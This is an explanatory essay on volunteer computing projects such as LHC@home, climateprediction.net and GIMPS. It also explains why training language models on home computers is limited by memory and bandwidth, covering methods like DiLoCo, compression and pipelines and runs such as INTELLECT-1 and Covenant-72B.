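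LHC@home started with simulations of protons circling the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. A work unit needs only a description of the accelerator and the particles' starting positions. Results are hard to check because a tiny rounding difference between computers can grow over many laps. Anderson cites a 2006 paper by McIntosh and colleagues, who got Fortran programs to return exactly the same bits on all the major platforms by choosing the right compilers, settings and mathematical libraries. The server can then send a second copy of a work unit to a different kind of computer and still compare the results.

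Rosetta@home predicted protein shapes by sampling. Each run made random changes to a protein chain, mostly keeping those that lowered its calculated energy, until the chain settled into a shape. The scientists then looked for the lowest-energy shapes among a very large number of runs. Recalculating the energy of a finished shape is much quicker than finding the shape, so a falsely reported energy would be easy to detect.

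### Climate runs that last for months

At climateprediction.net, based at Oxford University, a work unit is a complete climate model. The scientists want thousands of slightly different runs to see how much the results vary. The runs are independent, but each takes from a few days to several months, according to the project's *System Requirements* page, which also warns that nobody else can finish a run that a volunteer abandons.

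The program therefore reports back during the run, every 10,802 half-hour steps, or about 225 simulated days, according to the project's *Technical FAQs*. Volunteers receive credit after each report, so someone who quits halfway still gets some.

Memory and transfer caused less trouble. The standard models need at least 512 megabytes of memory per core, the regional ones need 768, and even a dial-up connection is fast enough. Dial-up is enough because the scientists gave up most of their data. According to an early *Data policy*, each run produced about 500 megabytes, of which the computer returned about 5. A 56-kilobit modem could upload 5 megabytes in 12 minutes, while the full output would have taken about 20 hours. The scientists therefore had to decide in advance what to keep and do as much of the analysis as possible on the volunteers' computers.

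Volunteers don't have to wait for another computer to confirm their results. Sparrow, Bowery and colleagues (2021), in *OpenIFS@home version 1*, cite earlier work showing that differences in hardware and software affect weather models much less than deliberate changes to their parameters. A small rounding difference acts like a small change in the starting weather, which the scientists vary anyway. This works because they study the whole collection of runs, so it would be little help to someone who needed to trust one particular run.

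The project also cannot use graphics cards, which supply most of a modern pool's speed. *System Requirements* says there is no realistic prospect of this changing because the code is so long and complex.

### Weather at high resolution

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly calculates how each cell affects its neighbours. Smaller cells capture mountains and storms better, but they need more memory and usually shorter time steps. Halving the width of the cells gives four times as many columns of air and about twice as many time steps, so the calculation takes roughly eight times as long.

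OpenIFS@home adapted a forecasting model designed for supercomputers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to run on a single core of a volunteer's PC. Sparrow and colleagues removed the code that lets many processors work together and set the grid spacing to 125 kilometres, compared with about 18 kilometres in ECMWF's own forecasts. Even at this coarse resolution, the program needed 5.37 gigabytes of memory and 3.2 gigabytes of disk space. It also ran only on Linux, which excluded about 90% of climateprediction.net's 10,000 active volunteers.

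Refining the grid from 125 to 18 kilometres would require about 48 times as many columns and, if the time steps shortened in proportion, about 335 times as much computing. The six-day test forecast took a median of 3.25 hours on volunteers' computers. At the finer resolution, it would take about 45 days on one core, far longer than the six days it covers. If memory grew with the number of columns, the forecast would need around 260 gigabytes.

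Volunteers' computers could run a very large number of coarse forecasts. The team ran 2,000 for Cyclone Karl, a storm that reached northern Europe in September 2016, using 250 slightly different starting states with eight random variations of each. Air pressure over northern Scotland fell to 1,001 hectopascals. The 2,000 forecasts averaged about 1,011, but a few went as low as the actual pressure. None of ECMWF's 51 forecasts at the same coarse resolution went that low, but they came from a newer version of the model, so the number of runs was not the only difference.

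ECMWF's finer forecasts did better than either, with pressures spread between 999 and 1,012. They were also the only forecasts to predict the nearly 20 millimetres of rain that fell around Bergen in a day, though the highest of the 2,000 coarse forecasts came close. Sparrow and colleagues think this was probably because the finer grid represented Norway's coastal mountains much better. More volunteers could make the estimate of unlikely outcomes more precise, but would not correct errors caused by the coarse grid.

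The African Rainfall Project also aimed for high resolution. It set out to simulate a year of weather over sub-Saharan Africa at a spacing of 1 kilometre, because the region's rainstorms can cover less than 100 square kilometres. Treinish, van de Giesen and Le Coz (2022) explain in *Meso-gamma-scale numerical weather simulations for sub-Saharan Africa via grid-based, distributed computing* that everything sent to volunteers through World Community Grid has to run independently, which is difficult for a weather model. The team divided the region into 35,609 overlapping squares, each 52 kilometres wide, and the year into two-day periods. A typical home computer could simulate one square for two days of weather in several hours.

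The weather in a square still depends on the weather around it, so each computer simulated a 468-kilometre square at a coarse resolution, then a 156-kilometre square inside it, and finally the 52-kilometre square in the middle. Historical weather data supplied the conditions at the outer edge. No computer had to contact another, but a storm could enter the middle square only through the coarser simulation around it, and each two-day piece started again from the historical data.

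Simulating the squares independently also meant repeating a lot of work. According to the African Rainfall Project's *Production of raw data files*, the squares' centres are 15.3 minutes of arc apart, or about 28 kilometres near the equator, so a typical place falls inside about 3.4 squares. The team could use the overlapping values to join the squares smoothly. In *High-resolution weather simulation for sub-Saharan Africa on the World Community Grid*, Le Coz, Yu and colleagues (2021) planned to measure the effect of dividing the area into squares by comparing the results with one large simulation, 500 by 1,000 kilometres, on the Dutch national supercomputer.

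If the home computers had run one connected simulation instead, they would have had to keep exchanging data from the edges of their squares. At the lowest failure rate Ryabinin and Gusev give, 5% of home computers per day, about 1,780 of the 35,609 machines would fail each day, or one every 49 seconds. Each failure would hold up the neighbouring squares and soon all the others.

The project ran into trouble with storage. A full year takes about 6.5 million work units, and the team expected 0.5 petabytes of output in more than 3 billion files. A typical home connection today could upload the average work unit's 77 megabytes in about ten seconds, but storing all the output was harder. Early on, a World Community Grid administrator, caitilarkin, reported in *Africa Rainfall Project* that the team was looking for ways to meet its large long-term storage needs.

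The project had hoped to finish in mid-2022. That December it stopped sending out work because the system in the Netherlands that stored its results had reached its limits, according to an update copied in the forum thread *Help find a cure for COVID-19, Cancer, Ebola, AIDS, and other stuff*. Volunteers still had the computing power to finish the work. In another thread, BOINC_News (2023), in *[WCG] Research update from the ARP team (March 2023)*, a participant quoted the team as saying it had about 265 days of results and wanted volunteers to complete the last 100. World Community Grid's *News* page announced a restart for November 2024 and said in July 2025 that the project was running again. In August 2026 it was still sending out work only intermittently.

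### Recorded collisions and quick answers

Home computers are much better suited to simulating particles than to searching through recorded collisions. A simulation can start from a short description and keep a processor busy for hours, while an analysis of recorded data may read a large file and do only a little arithmetic on each part.

Suppose a work unit needs a 1-gigabyte file and 10 seconds of processing. At 12 megabytes per second, the download takes 83 seconds, so a computer that handles one file at a time is idle almost 90% of the time. The project's own connection would be a bigger problem, because ten thousand computers downloading at that speed would need 120 gigabytes per second. Locality scheduling helps if many work units use the same file, but not if each one needs a new file.

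CERN's collision software was also hard to run on donated machines because it needs a particular Linux setup and most volunteers use Windows. CERN helped develop a way to run BOINC work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This let LHC@home send out simulations of collisions as well as beams. The virtual machine required a larger download and more memory, and it did not improve the ratio of arithmetic to data. The main analysis of recorded collisions stayed on CERN's international network of computing centres.

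Donated machines are also unsuited to work that needs an answer within seconds, because tasks can wait in a queue for hours before they start. In the OpenIFS@home test, forecasts waited a median of 45.64 hours before their 3.25 hours of computing. Half the results were back after about 52 hours and 80% after 81. That was fast enough for research on a storm from 2016, but a forecaster who waited for 80% of the results would have received them more than three days into the six-day forecast. The test used a small development pool, so a larger one might have started the work sooner.

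BOINC is a poor choice for urgent work because its server has to wait for a computer to contact it. Anderson says that supporting quick answers would mean reworking all of the scheduling. BOINC would need to predict how much running times vary as well as their average, and it might have to send the same work unit to several computers and use the first reply. These are limits of the software more than of the machines. A home computer with an open connection can receive a request in a fraction of a second. An AI model that answers users' questions would need a system that keeps such connections open and can handle an owner closing a laptop partway through an answer.

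### The prime that rented graphics cards found

For 28 years, volunteers' ordinary PCs found every GIMPS prime. Then in October 2024, Luke Durant, a former Nvidia employee, discovered 2^136,279,841 − 1 using rented cloud machines. The number has 41,024,320 digits, over 16 million more than the previous record. According to GIMPS (2024), Durant had been running its software in the cloud for almost a year, and by the time of the discovery he had thousands of server graphics cards in 24 data-centre regions across 17 countries.

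On 11 October a Fermat test on an Nvidia A100 card in Dublin indicated that the number was probably prime. A positive result from this test is almost certain to be right but is not a proof. The next day a Lucas–Lehmer test on an H100 in San Antonio, Texas, confirmed that the number was prime. Other participants then repeated the Lucas–Lehmer test using several programs on Intel processors and on AMD and Nvidia graphics cards.

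The search still suited scattered machines when Durant succeeded. His own cards were spread across many data centres and never needed to work together on a single number. He had a large supply of fast hardware that could run all day. Data-centre cards also have an advantage because the main GIMPS programs rely on 64-bit arithmetic. The H100's standard 64-bit peak is 34 trillion FLOP/s, compared with about 1.3 trillion for the RTX 4090, a top home gaming card released in 2022.

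This speed was expensive. Popular Science's headline was *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*, while the GIMPS award was $3,000. At $2 per card per hour, $2 million would run 2,000 cards for about three weeks, so Durant must have paid much less per hour or used his full fleet for only a small part of the year. Finding a prime takes luck, so one discovery is weak evidence of how his total output compared with everyone else's. But GIMPS calls him its most prolific contributor, so it was not a complete surprise that he found the next one.

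Volunteers remain important to the search. Thousands of them had ruled out millions of other candidates. Mihai Preda had written the graphics-card program that Durant used, and had made it available to every participant. GIMPS officially credits Durant, Preda, George Woltman and Aaron Blosser, with "et al." for everyone else.

### How AlphaFold replaced Rosetta@home's sampling

Rosetta@home used to tell volunteers that accurate protein prediction needed more computing power than the world's largest supercomputers had, and that only volunteers could provide it. That may have been a fair estimate for its sampling method. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, instead used a neural network trained on protein structures that laboratories had already measured and on comparisons between related proteins. In 2020 it won the field's main prediction contest by a wide margin.

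DeepMind trained AlphaFold on closely connected chips in a data centre. Once trained, the network could often predict a structure in minutes on one graphics card, without first generating a huge number of random shapes. Home computers could have run many of these predictions, but scientists no longer needed hundreds of thousands of runs for one protein.

In March 2025 Rosetta@home confirmed that scientists were using it less for structure prediction because of the neural networks AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold came from the same University of Washington laboratory as Rosetta@home, and that laboratory had also moved much of its design work to neural networks. Its Institute for Protein Design says one of these networks, ProteinMPNN, suggests amino-acid sequences for a given shape in about a second and outperforms the institute's earlier tools in laboratory tests.

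The project still had work that the neural networks did badly. AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold could not handle peptides (short chains of amino acids) that contained unusual amino acids or mixed mirror-image forms. Rosetta's energy calculations have terms for these, so the scientists planned to have volunteers sample hundreds of thousands of shapes for each newly designed peptide. They also planned to combine Rosetta with neural networks to search large collections of small molecules for possible drugs.

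On 17 May 2026, Rosetta@home had 4.6 million registered computers, but its server had no jobs waiting and only nine in progress. The project estimated its speed at 0.717 trillion FLOP/s, about 1/1,400 of the petaflop that Anderson had reported for it in 2018. It had warned volunteers in 2020 to expect quiet periods between large batches, so one day's figures could exaggerate the decline.

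## Why training strains home machines, and what reduces the strain

Training a large AI model takes more memory and a much faster connection than a home computer has, unlike running a finished network such as AlphaFold. Researchers have found ways to reduce both requirements, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, but each method has drawbacks.

### A home computer in 2026

Every month, Valve surveys the computers of people who use Steam, its online games shop. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November survey, says that 35% of users had 8 gigabytes of VRAM, 21% had 12, 17% had 16 and only 2.3% had 24. For RAM, 41% had 16 gigabytes and 37% had 32. Steam users play computer games, so the average home machine is probably weaker.

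The VRAM shares are not fully reliable. In one month, the 8-gigabyte share rose by 8 percentage points and the 16-gigabyte share fell by 9. A change in measurement seems more likely than IT之家's explanation, new mainstream cards, because so many people could hardly have replaced their cards in a month. PC Gamer (2026) had already reported that Valve fixed a fault in how Steam recorded the VRAM of some cards. When the July survey put 16 gigabytes narrowly ahead of 8, HotHardware guessed that Steam was counting ordinary memory that computers share with a built-in graphics chip. A typical gaming card probably has 8 to 12 gigabytes, but the exact proportions are uncertain.

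Measurements of home connections also depend on the method. ISPreview's *2025 vs 2024* (2025) gives the testing company Ookla's worldwide medians for fixed lines as 57 megabits per second for uploads and 107 for downloads, with a delay of 9 milliseconds. SpeedOf.Me's *The State of Internet Speed* (2026) found 39 megabits per second for uploads from desktop computers, with a delay of 35 milliseconds. SpeedOf.Me, a competitor of Ookla, explains that Ookla sends several streams of data at once to a server inside the user's own internet provider, while its own test sends one stream across the open internet.

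The same gap appears within the United States. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* gives a median upload speed of 68 megabits per second in early 2026, three times the figure for early 2022, while SpeedOf.Me gives 38.5. Computers training a model together would send data across the open internet, as SpeedOf.Me's test does, but their software could open several streams, as Ookla's does. Epoch AI's figure of 60 megabits per second is therefore reasonable, if slightly generous.

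Individual connections vary much more than the medians. T-Mobile's wireless home service had a median upload speed of 18 megabits per second (Mbps) in mid-2026, the fastest of three American carriers IEEE ComSoc compared. Telecompaper's *Speedtest analysis highlights cable uplink progress in US and Canada* reports 224 Mbps in areas where the cable company Spectrum had upgraded most of its network. Vietnam's national median was 280 Mbps in October 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Internet cố định Việt Nam tăng 3 bậc* (2026).

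### One training step and the memory it needs

A language model learns by predicting text. The training program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in batches. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model to find how a small change in each weight, or parameter, would have affected the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for every weight. A procedure called an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and the next step begins.

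The computer has to store much more than the weights. Most training uses mixed precision, doing the bulk of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers because they are smaller and faster. Rounding to 16 bits could erase the small change each step makes to a weight, so the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight as well, which it uses to set how far the weight moves.

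| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

For a model with 8 billion parameters, this comes to

8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 gigabytes

Sixteen 8-gigabyte cards could barely hold that, and they would have no room for activations, the intermediate values that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs. By the same count, one 8-gigabyte card could train a model of at most 500 million parameters.

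Storing Adam's two averages with 8 bits each reduces the total memory needed to 10 bytes per parameter, or 80 gigabytes. A program can also move the optimizer's numbers into the computer's ordinary memory, but at full precision those alone take 96 gigabytes, three times what a 32-gigabyte machine has.

### Sending updates over a home connection

Data parallelism is the simplest way to train a model on many machines. Each machine holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the machines average their gradients after every step.

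Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each machine has to send its gradient and receive the average, with 32 bits for each number:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

The exchange for one update would take about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3's training used 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million tokens, this takes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last about 5,000 years. Every home computer would also need nearly 11 terabytes of memory.

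Data centres use far faster connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe links that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, with delays of a few microseconds. Each update of the 8-billion-parameter model requires moving 64 gigabytes, which takes 1.3 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second but 2 hours and 22 minutes over the home connection.

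Suppose 1,000 home computers train that model, setting aside for now that none of them could hold it. Each sustains 10 trillion FLOP/s, and they split each batch of 4 million tokens evenly. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each computer would process its 4,000 tokens in 19 seconds, then exchange updates for more than two hours. It would do about 3,000 operations for every byte it moved, but at these card and connection speeds it would need to do about 1.3 million per byte to keep the card busy.

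A larger model would not improve this ratio, because computation and traffic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The machines have to process more tokens between exchanges, send less in each exchange, or keep computing while they send.

### Exchanging updates less often

In DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, all the machines start with the same weights. Each one trains independently on its own data for many steps, using an ordinary optimizer. The machines then average the total changes they made, a second optimizer applies that average to the starting weights, and every machine begins the next round from the result.

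According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues found that machines could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging only every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. In the example above, each machine would compute for 2 hours and 40 minutes, then spend 2 hours and 22 minutes on the exchange, so it would be computing more than half the time.

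This differs from ordinary training because each copy adjusts to its own data, and the average of several copies may be worse than a single copy trained on all the data. Longer rounds also mean that more work can be lost when a computer goes offline. SETI@home's computers were free for an average of about five hours at a time, but most free periods were much shorter. Many home machines would drop out before the end of a round lasting 2 hours and 40 minutes.

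### Sending smaller updates

Quantization also reduces traffic, by sending each number with fewer bits. An 8-bit number is a quarter the size of a 32-bit one, and a 4-bit number is an eighth. Epoch AI puts the saving at these sizes at two to four times, which would be right for updates that started at 16 bits. Some researchers have tried one bit per number, but nobody has yet shown that this works at scale.

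The machines can also leave out most of the update. In top-k sparsification, each machine sends only the largest changes. In random sparsification, it sends a random selection. If the machines send a quarter of the numbers at 4 bits each, the values take up 1/32 of the original space. With top-k, though, the receiver also needs to know which weights the numbers belong to, and a simple list with one bit per weight would double the size of the message. Random sparsification doesn't need this list if all the machines generate the same random selection.

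Both methods lose information, and error feedback recovers much of it. Each machine keeps the difference between the change it calculated and the change it sent, then adds that difference to its next update. Suppose a machine calculates a change of 0.4 to a weight in each of five rounds but can send only whole numbers. Without error feedback, it would send 0 every time, and the weight would never move. With error feedback, it sends 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which adds up to the correct total of 2. But the corrections arrive late, and the machine has to store a leftover amount for every weight. At 32 bits each, that is another 32 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model, although it can stay in ordinary memory between exchanges.

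Nous Research's optimizer, DeMo, uses a related idea. It sends large changes first and lets small ones accumulate until they are big enough to send.

### Computing during the exchange

Machines can keep training while they exchange updates. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 method by Douillard and colleagues, divides the parameters into groups and exchanges one group at a time. Epoch AI reports that combining this with less frequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers reduces the demand on the connection by a factor of 100 compared with plain data parallelism. The drawback is that the weights in each group have already changed by the time their average arrives.

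The following table adds these methods one at a time to the example of 1,000 computers, for a training run of 500 billion tokens.

| Method | Computing per round | Exchange per round | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 19 seconds | 2 h 22 min | 34 years |
| 500 local steps | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 22 min | 52 days |
| Also send 8-bit numbers | 2 h 40 min | 36 min | 34 days |
| Also compute during the exchange | 2 h 40 min | No waiting | 28 days |

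Most of the improvement comes from exchanging less often. With 100 local steps instead of 500, the 8-bit exchange would take slightly longer than the computing, and the run would still last only 31 days if the two overlapped perfectly. But these times assume that every computer always runs at full speed and has enough memory for the whole model, and they leave out the loss of quality.

### The penalty for many copies

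DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI cites a 2025 paper by Charles and colleagues in which training with eight copies instead of one took about 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same quality. Extrapolating to 10,000 copies, Epoch AI estimates that training would need about six times as much computing as it would in one place.

The estimate assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of copies multiplies the cost by another 1.5. For M copies, the penalty is then

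1.5^(log₈ M) ≈ M^0.195

For 1,000 copies the penalty is about 3.8, so the 28-day run would take about 107 days to produce an equally good model. Doubling the number of machines would increase the pool's useful output by only about 75%.

Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and 10,000 is so far from eight that the true penalty could be much smaller or larger. The estimate is still a better guide than assuming that 10,000 home computers are 10,000 times as useful as one.

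### Splitting the model among home computers

Exchanging updates more efficiently doesn't reduce the 128 gigabytes each machine needs, because each still holds a full copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism lowers that requirement by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The machine with the first layers processes a small batch and sends its activations to the machine with the next layers, and so on. The backward pass then sends gradients back along the chain. To avoid waiting, the machines work on several small batches at once, each at a different point in the chain.

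Pluralis Research's system, Agora, divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages. At 16 bytes per parameter, each stage would take almost 20 gigabytes. Most cards in the Steam survey could not hold that unless the software saved memory in some other way. Using more stages would make each one smaller but lengthen the chain.

The chain must also move a lot of data. Suppose each stage of the 8-billion-parameter model outputs 4,096 numbers, called activations, for each token, and each small batch has 4,096 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the activations for one batch take up 34 megabytes, which is consistent with the hundreds of megabits that Avraham and colleagues give for each small batch. A home connection would take 4.5 seconds to send them. A card running at 10 trillion FLOP/s would finish the forward pass through one of seven stages in 0.9 seconds, so it would spend most of its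 time waiting.

Pluralis reduces this traffic about 100-fold by restricting the activations to a small subspace, which means the 4,096 numbers have to be a mixture of a few dozen fixed patterns. The sending machine transmits only the amount of each pattern, and the receiving machine rebuilds the full list. The transfer then takes about 45 milliseconds, not much more than the 35-millisecond delay that SpeedOf.Me measured. The drawback is that the model, unlike an ordinary one, has to work within this restriction.

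Pipelines may also reduce the penalty for many copies. If 16 computers share each copy, 1,000 computers hold about 62 copies, and the same extrapolation gives a penalty of 2.2 instead of 3.8. Machines that hold the same stage still have to keep their weights similar, which they do in Agora by averaging a small, fixed fraction of the weights at a time in the background. Charles and colleagues measured the penalty for DiLoCo, so it may be different for Agora's averaging method.

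In 2020, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed another way to split the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A home computer can hold some of the experts, and if it goes offline, the model can send tokens to experts on other machines.

### Why wider models make pipelines more efficient

Pipelines have an advantage that data parallelism lacks, which a 2023 paper on a system called SWARM calls the square-cube law. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations, but each table has only n² numbers to send, so the computing grows faster than the traffic as n increases.

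The same is true of a language model's width, meaning how many numbers it passes from layer to layer for each token. In a standard design, a layer of width d has about 12d² parameters. The forward pass does about 24d² operations per token and then sends d numbers, or 2d bytes at 16 bits each. If each machine holds one layer, this gives

24d² ÷ 2d = 12d operations per byte

Doubling the width quadruples the computing but only doubles the traffic. The ratio is about 49,000 operations per byte at a width of 4,096 and about 98,000 at 8,192. Both are far below the 1.3 million that the home card and connection need, so the pipeline would still need compression or several layers on each machine.

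The advantage also disappears when a layer no longer fits on one card. At 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-gigabyte card can hold a layer no wider than about 6,400, even without its activations. A layer of width 16,384 needs about 52 gigabytes, so several home computers would have to share it. Sharing a layer involves so much traffic that data centres usually do it only between chips in the same server. The square-cube law therefore helps a pool of cards with more memory more than a pool of typical ones.

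### Slow and missing machines

When every machine has to finish a step before the next can begin, they all have to wait for the slowest. Failures are a problem even in data centres. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Llama 3 405B, which ran on 16,384 chips and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Data centre operators can replace a faulty chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

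A pool of home computers running standard training software would spend most of its time restarting. The software fixes the list of participants at the start, and if one disappears during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit passes and then the whole job stops. At the failure rates Ryabinin and Gusev expect, between 5 and 20 of 1,000 computers would fail during a single exchange of 2 hours and 22 minutes.

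In Agora, separate programs called trainers direct the work, and they don't need graphics cards. A trainer sends each small batch through one machine per stage. It gives more work to faster machines and skips any that have stopped responding. Machines can join during a run, but they start with out-of-date weights, so Agora limits how quickly they join.

Pluralis tested its own system with a 1-billion-parameter model, about an eighth the size of its main one. Training tolerated a tenfold difference in machine speed. Results got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and they recovered once Agora removed the failing machines. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how the same conditions would affect a much larger model.

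Agora's design also assumes connections of hundreds of megabits per second, several times the worldwide median home upload speed. Organizers of a volunteer network can ask for people with good connections, but a pool of typical home machines would have to work with slower ones.

### Training on a model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, puts less strain on connections. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the optimizer changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. A machine that only produces attempts doesn't need a gradient or an optimizer, and it sends back mostly text. Epoch AI says these machines often use weights two to five steps out of date, so they can keep working while they download newer ones.

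Much of this work resembles inference, so it suits scattered machines better than ordinary training does. But other machines have to update the weights, which takes a lot of memory. The pool also has to start with an already trained model.

### The largest tests so far

The main experiments have combined these methods in different ways, according to Epoch AI and, for Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues.

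| Project | Parameters | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | DiLoCo with 100 local steps, 8-bit updates |
| CocktailSGD | Up to 20 billion | Quantization and sparsification, for further training of existing models |
| Covenant72B | 72 billion (in progress in December 2025) | SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo with compression and sparsification |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Pipeline with compressed activations, partial averaging in the background |

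Epoch AI thinks this kind of training could produce much larger models than INTELLECT-1, which used only two of the basic methods. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of them, would in theory allow a model eight times as large with the same traffic. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size, so such a run would use about 64 times as much computing. INTELLECT-1's machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then stopped for 7 to exchange updates. Epoch AI estimates that computing during the exchange would allow the model to double in size again. It warns that many of these methods are untested at scale or in combination, and that some will not work.

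This estimate is based on much faster connections than most homes have. Each machine in INTELLECT-1 had to move 20 gigabytes per exchange, if it sent and received every 8-bit number once. Moving that much in 7 minutes takes about 380 megabits per second. At 60 megabits per second, the exchange would take 44 minutes, longer than the computing between exchanges. A pool of typical home computers would need some of Epoch AI's proposed savings even to train a model of INTELLECT-1's size without long waits.

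## Models trained over the internet so far

Several groups have used these methods to train complete language models over the internet. In a small project in 2021, some of the machines were ordinary home computers. The larger models were trained on data-centre servers or on powerful graphics cards that few people have at home.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
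| sahajBERT, 2021 | 17 million | – | About 4 × 10²⁰ (estimated) | Home computers, free cloud accounts and 16 rented cards |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 data-centre servers |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ (calculated) | Probably data-centre servers |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ (calculated) | Data-centre servers |
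| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' machines at once, plus 44 of the operator's |

The calculated totals assume six operations per parameter for each token.

### A Bengali model trained by volunteers

Bengali has more than 230 million native speakers, but in 2021 few AI models had been trained for it. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other volunteers to train a Bengali model called sahajBERT.

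The volunteers used 91 devices, some at home and some through free accounts on cloud platforms. The graphics cards ranged from the GTX 1060, a modest gaming card, to the V100, which Nvidia made for data centres. There were usually 15 to 35 devices active at once, depending on the time of day, and the organizers added 16 rented cloud cards.

Training took 8 days and was 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100s in one place, so the whole pool did the work of about 14 V100s. If the V100s ran at 30% of their 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the training used about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

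The volunteers' model, sahajBERT, was virtually as good as the one from the comparison run after the same number of training steps. Diskin and colleagues also compared sahajBERT with XLM-R, a model that other researchers had trained on 500 data-centre graphics cards. sahajBERT was better at classifying news stories (92.0% against 90.1%) and slightly worse at recognising names (95.5 against 96.5 on a 100-point scale). XLM-R had 560 million parameters but covered 100 languages, so a model devoted to Bengali had an advantage.

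Home computers could do this work because the model was small. At 16 bytes per parameter, the data structures needed to train it take about 270 megabytes, which fits on almost any graphics card. A full 32-bit update is 68 megabytes, which a typical home connection today can upload in 9 seconds. The model also used the same weights in every layer, so each device did a lot of computing for every weight it sent. The average device transferred 6.95 gigabytes per hour, or about 15 megabits per second.

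### Larger models on data-centre servers

INTELLECT-1 had almost 600 times as many parameters. Its developer, Prime Intellect, got the computing from 30 companies and individuals, but they supplied servers with eight H100 cards each. Up to 14 servers in five countries worked at once, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The servers' connections carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second, at least eight times as much as a typical home upload.

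The servers spent 83% of their time computing when they were spread over three continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States. Overall, they trained at 36 to 41% of their rated peak speed. This is a good result for an internet run, but it depended on servers rarely joining or leaving. A new one joined every few days, and the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. About 1,400 new computers joined SETI@home each day, or about one a minute, so pausing for each one would leave a pool like that no time to train.

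*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later compared INTELLECT-1 with LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta had trained in a data centre, on seven standard tests. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven, mostly by small margins. The gap was larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, with INTELLECT-1 scoring 32.7% and LLaMA-2-7B 41.7%. LLaMA-2-7B was trained on different text with about 40% more computing, so training over the internet can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computing to train.

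Consilience, from Nous Research, used nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests. On MMLU it scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues describe Consilience as an ongoing project and tested a model from its first run, so the low scores may reflect that version more than training over the internet. Its participants probably used servers, because each needed a full copy of the model, which takes hundreds of gigabytes during training.

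Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre cards newer than the H100, could help train Covenant-72B, the largest model in the table. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. A full copy of the model needs about 1.15 terabytes of memory during training, at 16 bytes per parameter.

The run had few participants. Each one processed 393,216 tokens per step, and the run lasted at least 110,000 steps, so the main phase's total of 1.09 trillion tokens implies an average of at most about 25 participants per step. Fewer took part than expected, so the developers had to lengthen the training schedule.

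Covenant-72B needed surprisingly little bandwidth for its size. The developers divided the weights into blocks of 4,096. Every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the change and 12 for its position:

4,096 × 32 bits ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

This reduced an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2, which a typical home connection could upload in under five minutes. Each participant also had to download everyone else's updates. With 25 participants, that is up to 47 gigabytes, which takes about an hour at 107 megabits per second, the median home download speed according to Ookla.

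Even with unlimited memory, a home computer would have been too slow to take part. One participant's share of those 30 steps takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a graphics card running at 10 trillion FLOP/s would need almost six days to complete it.

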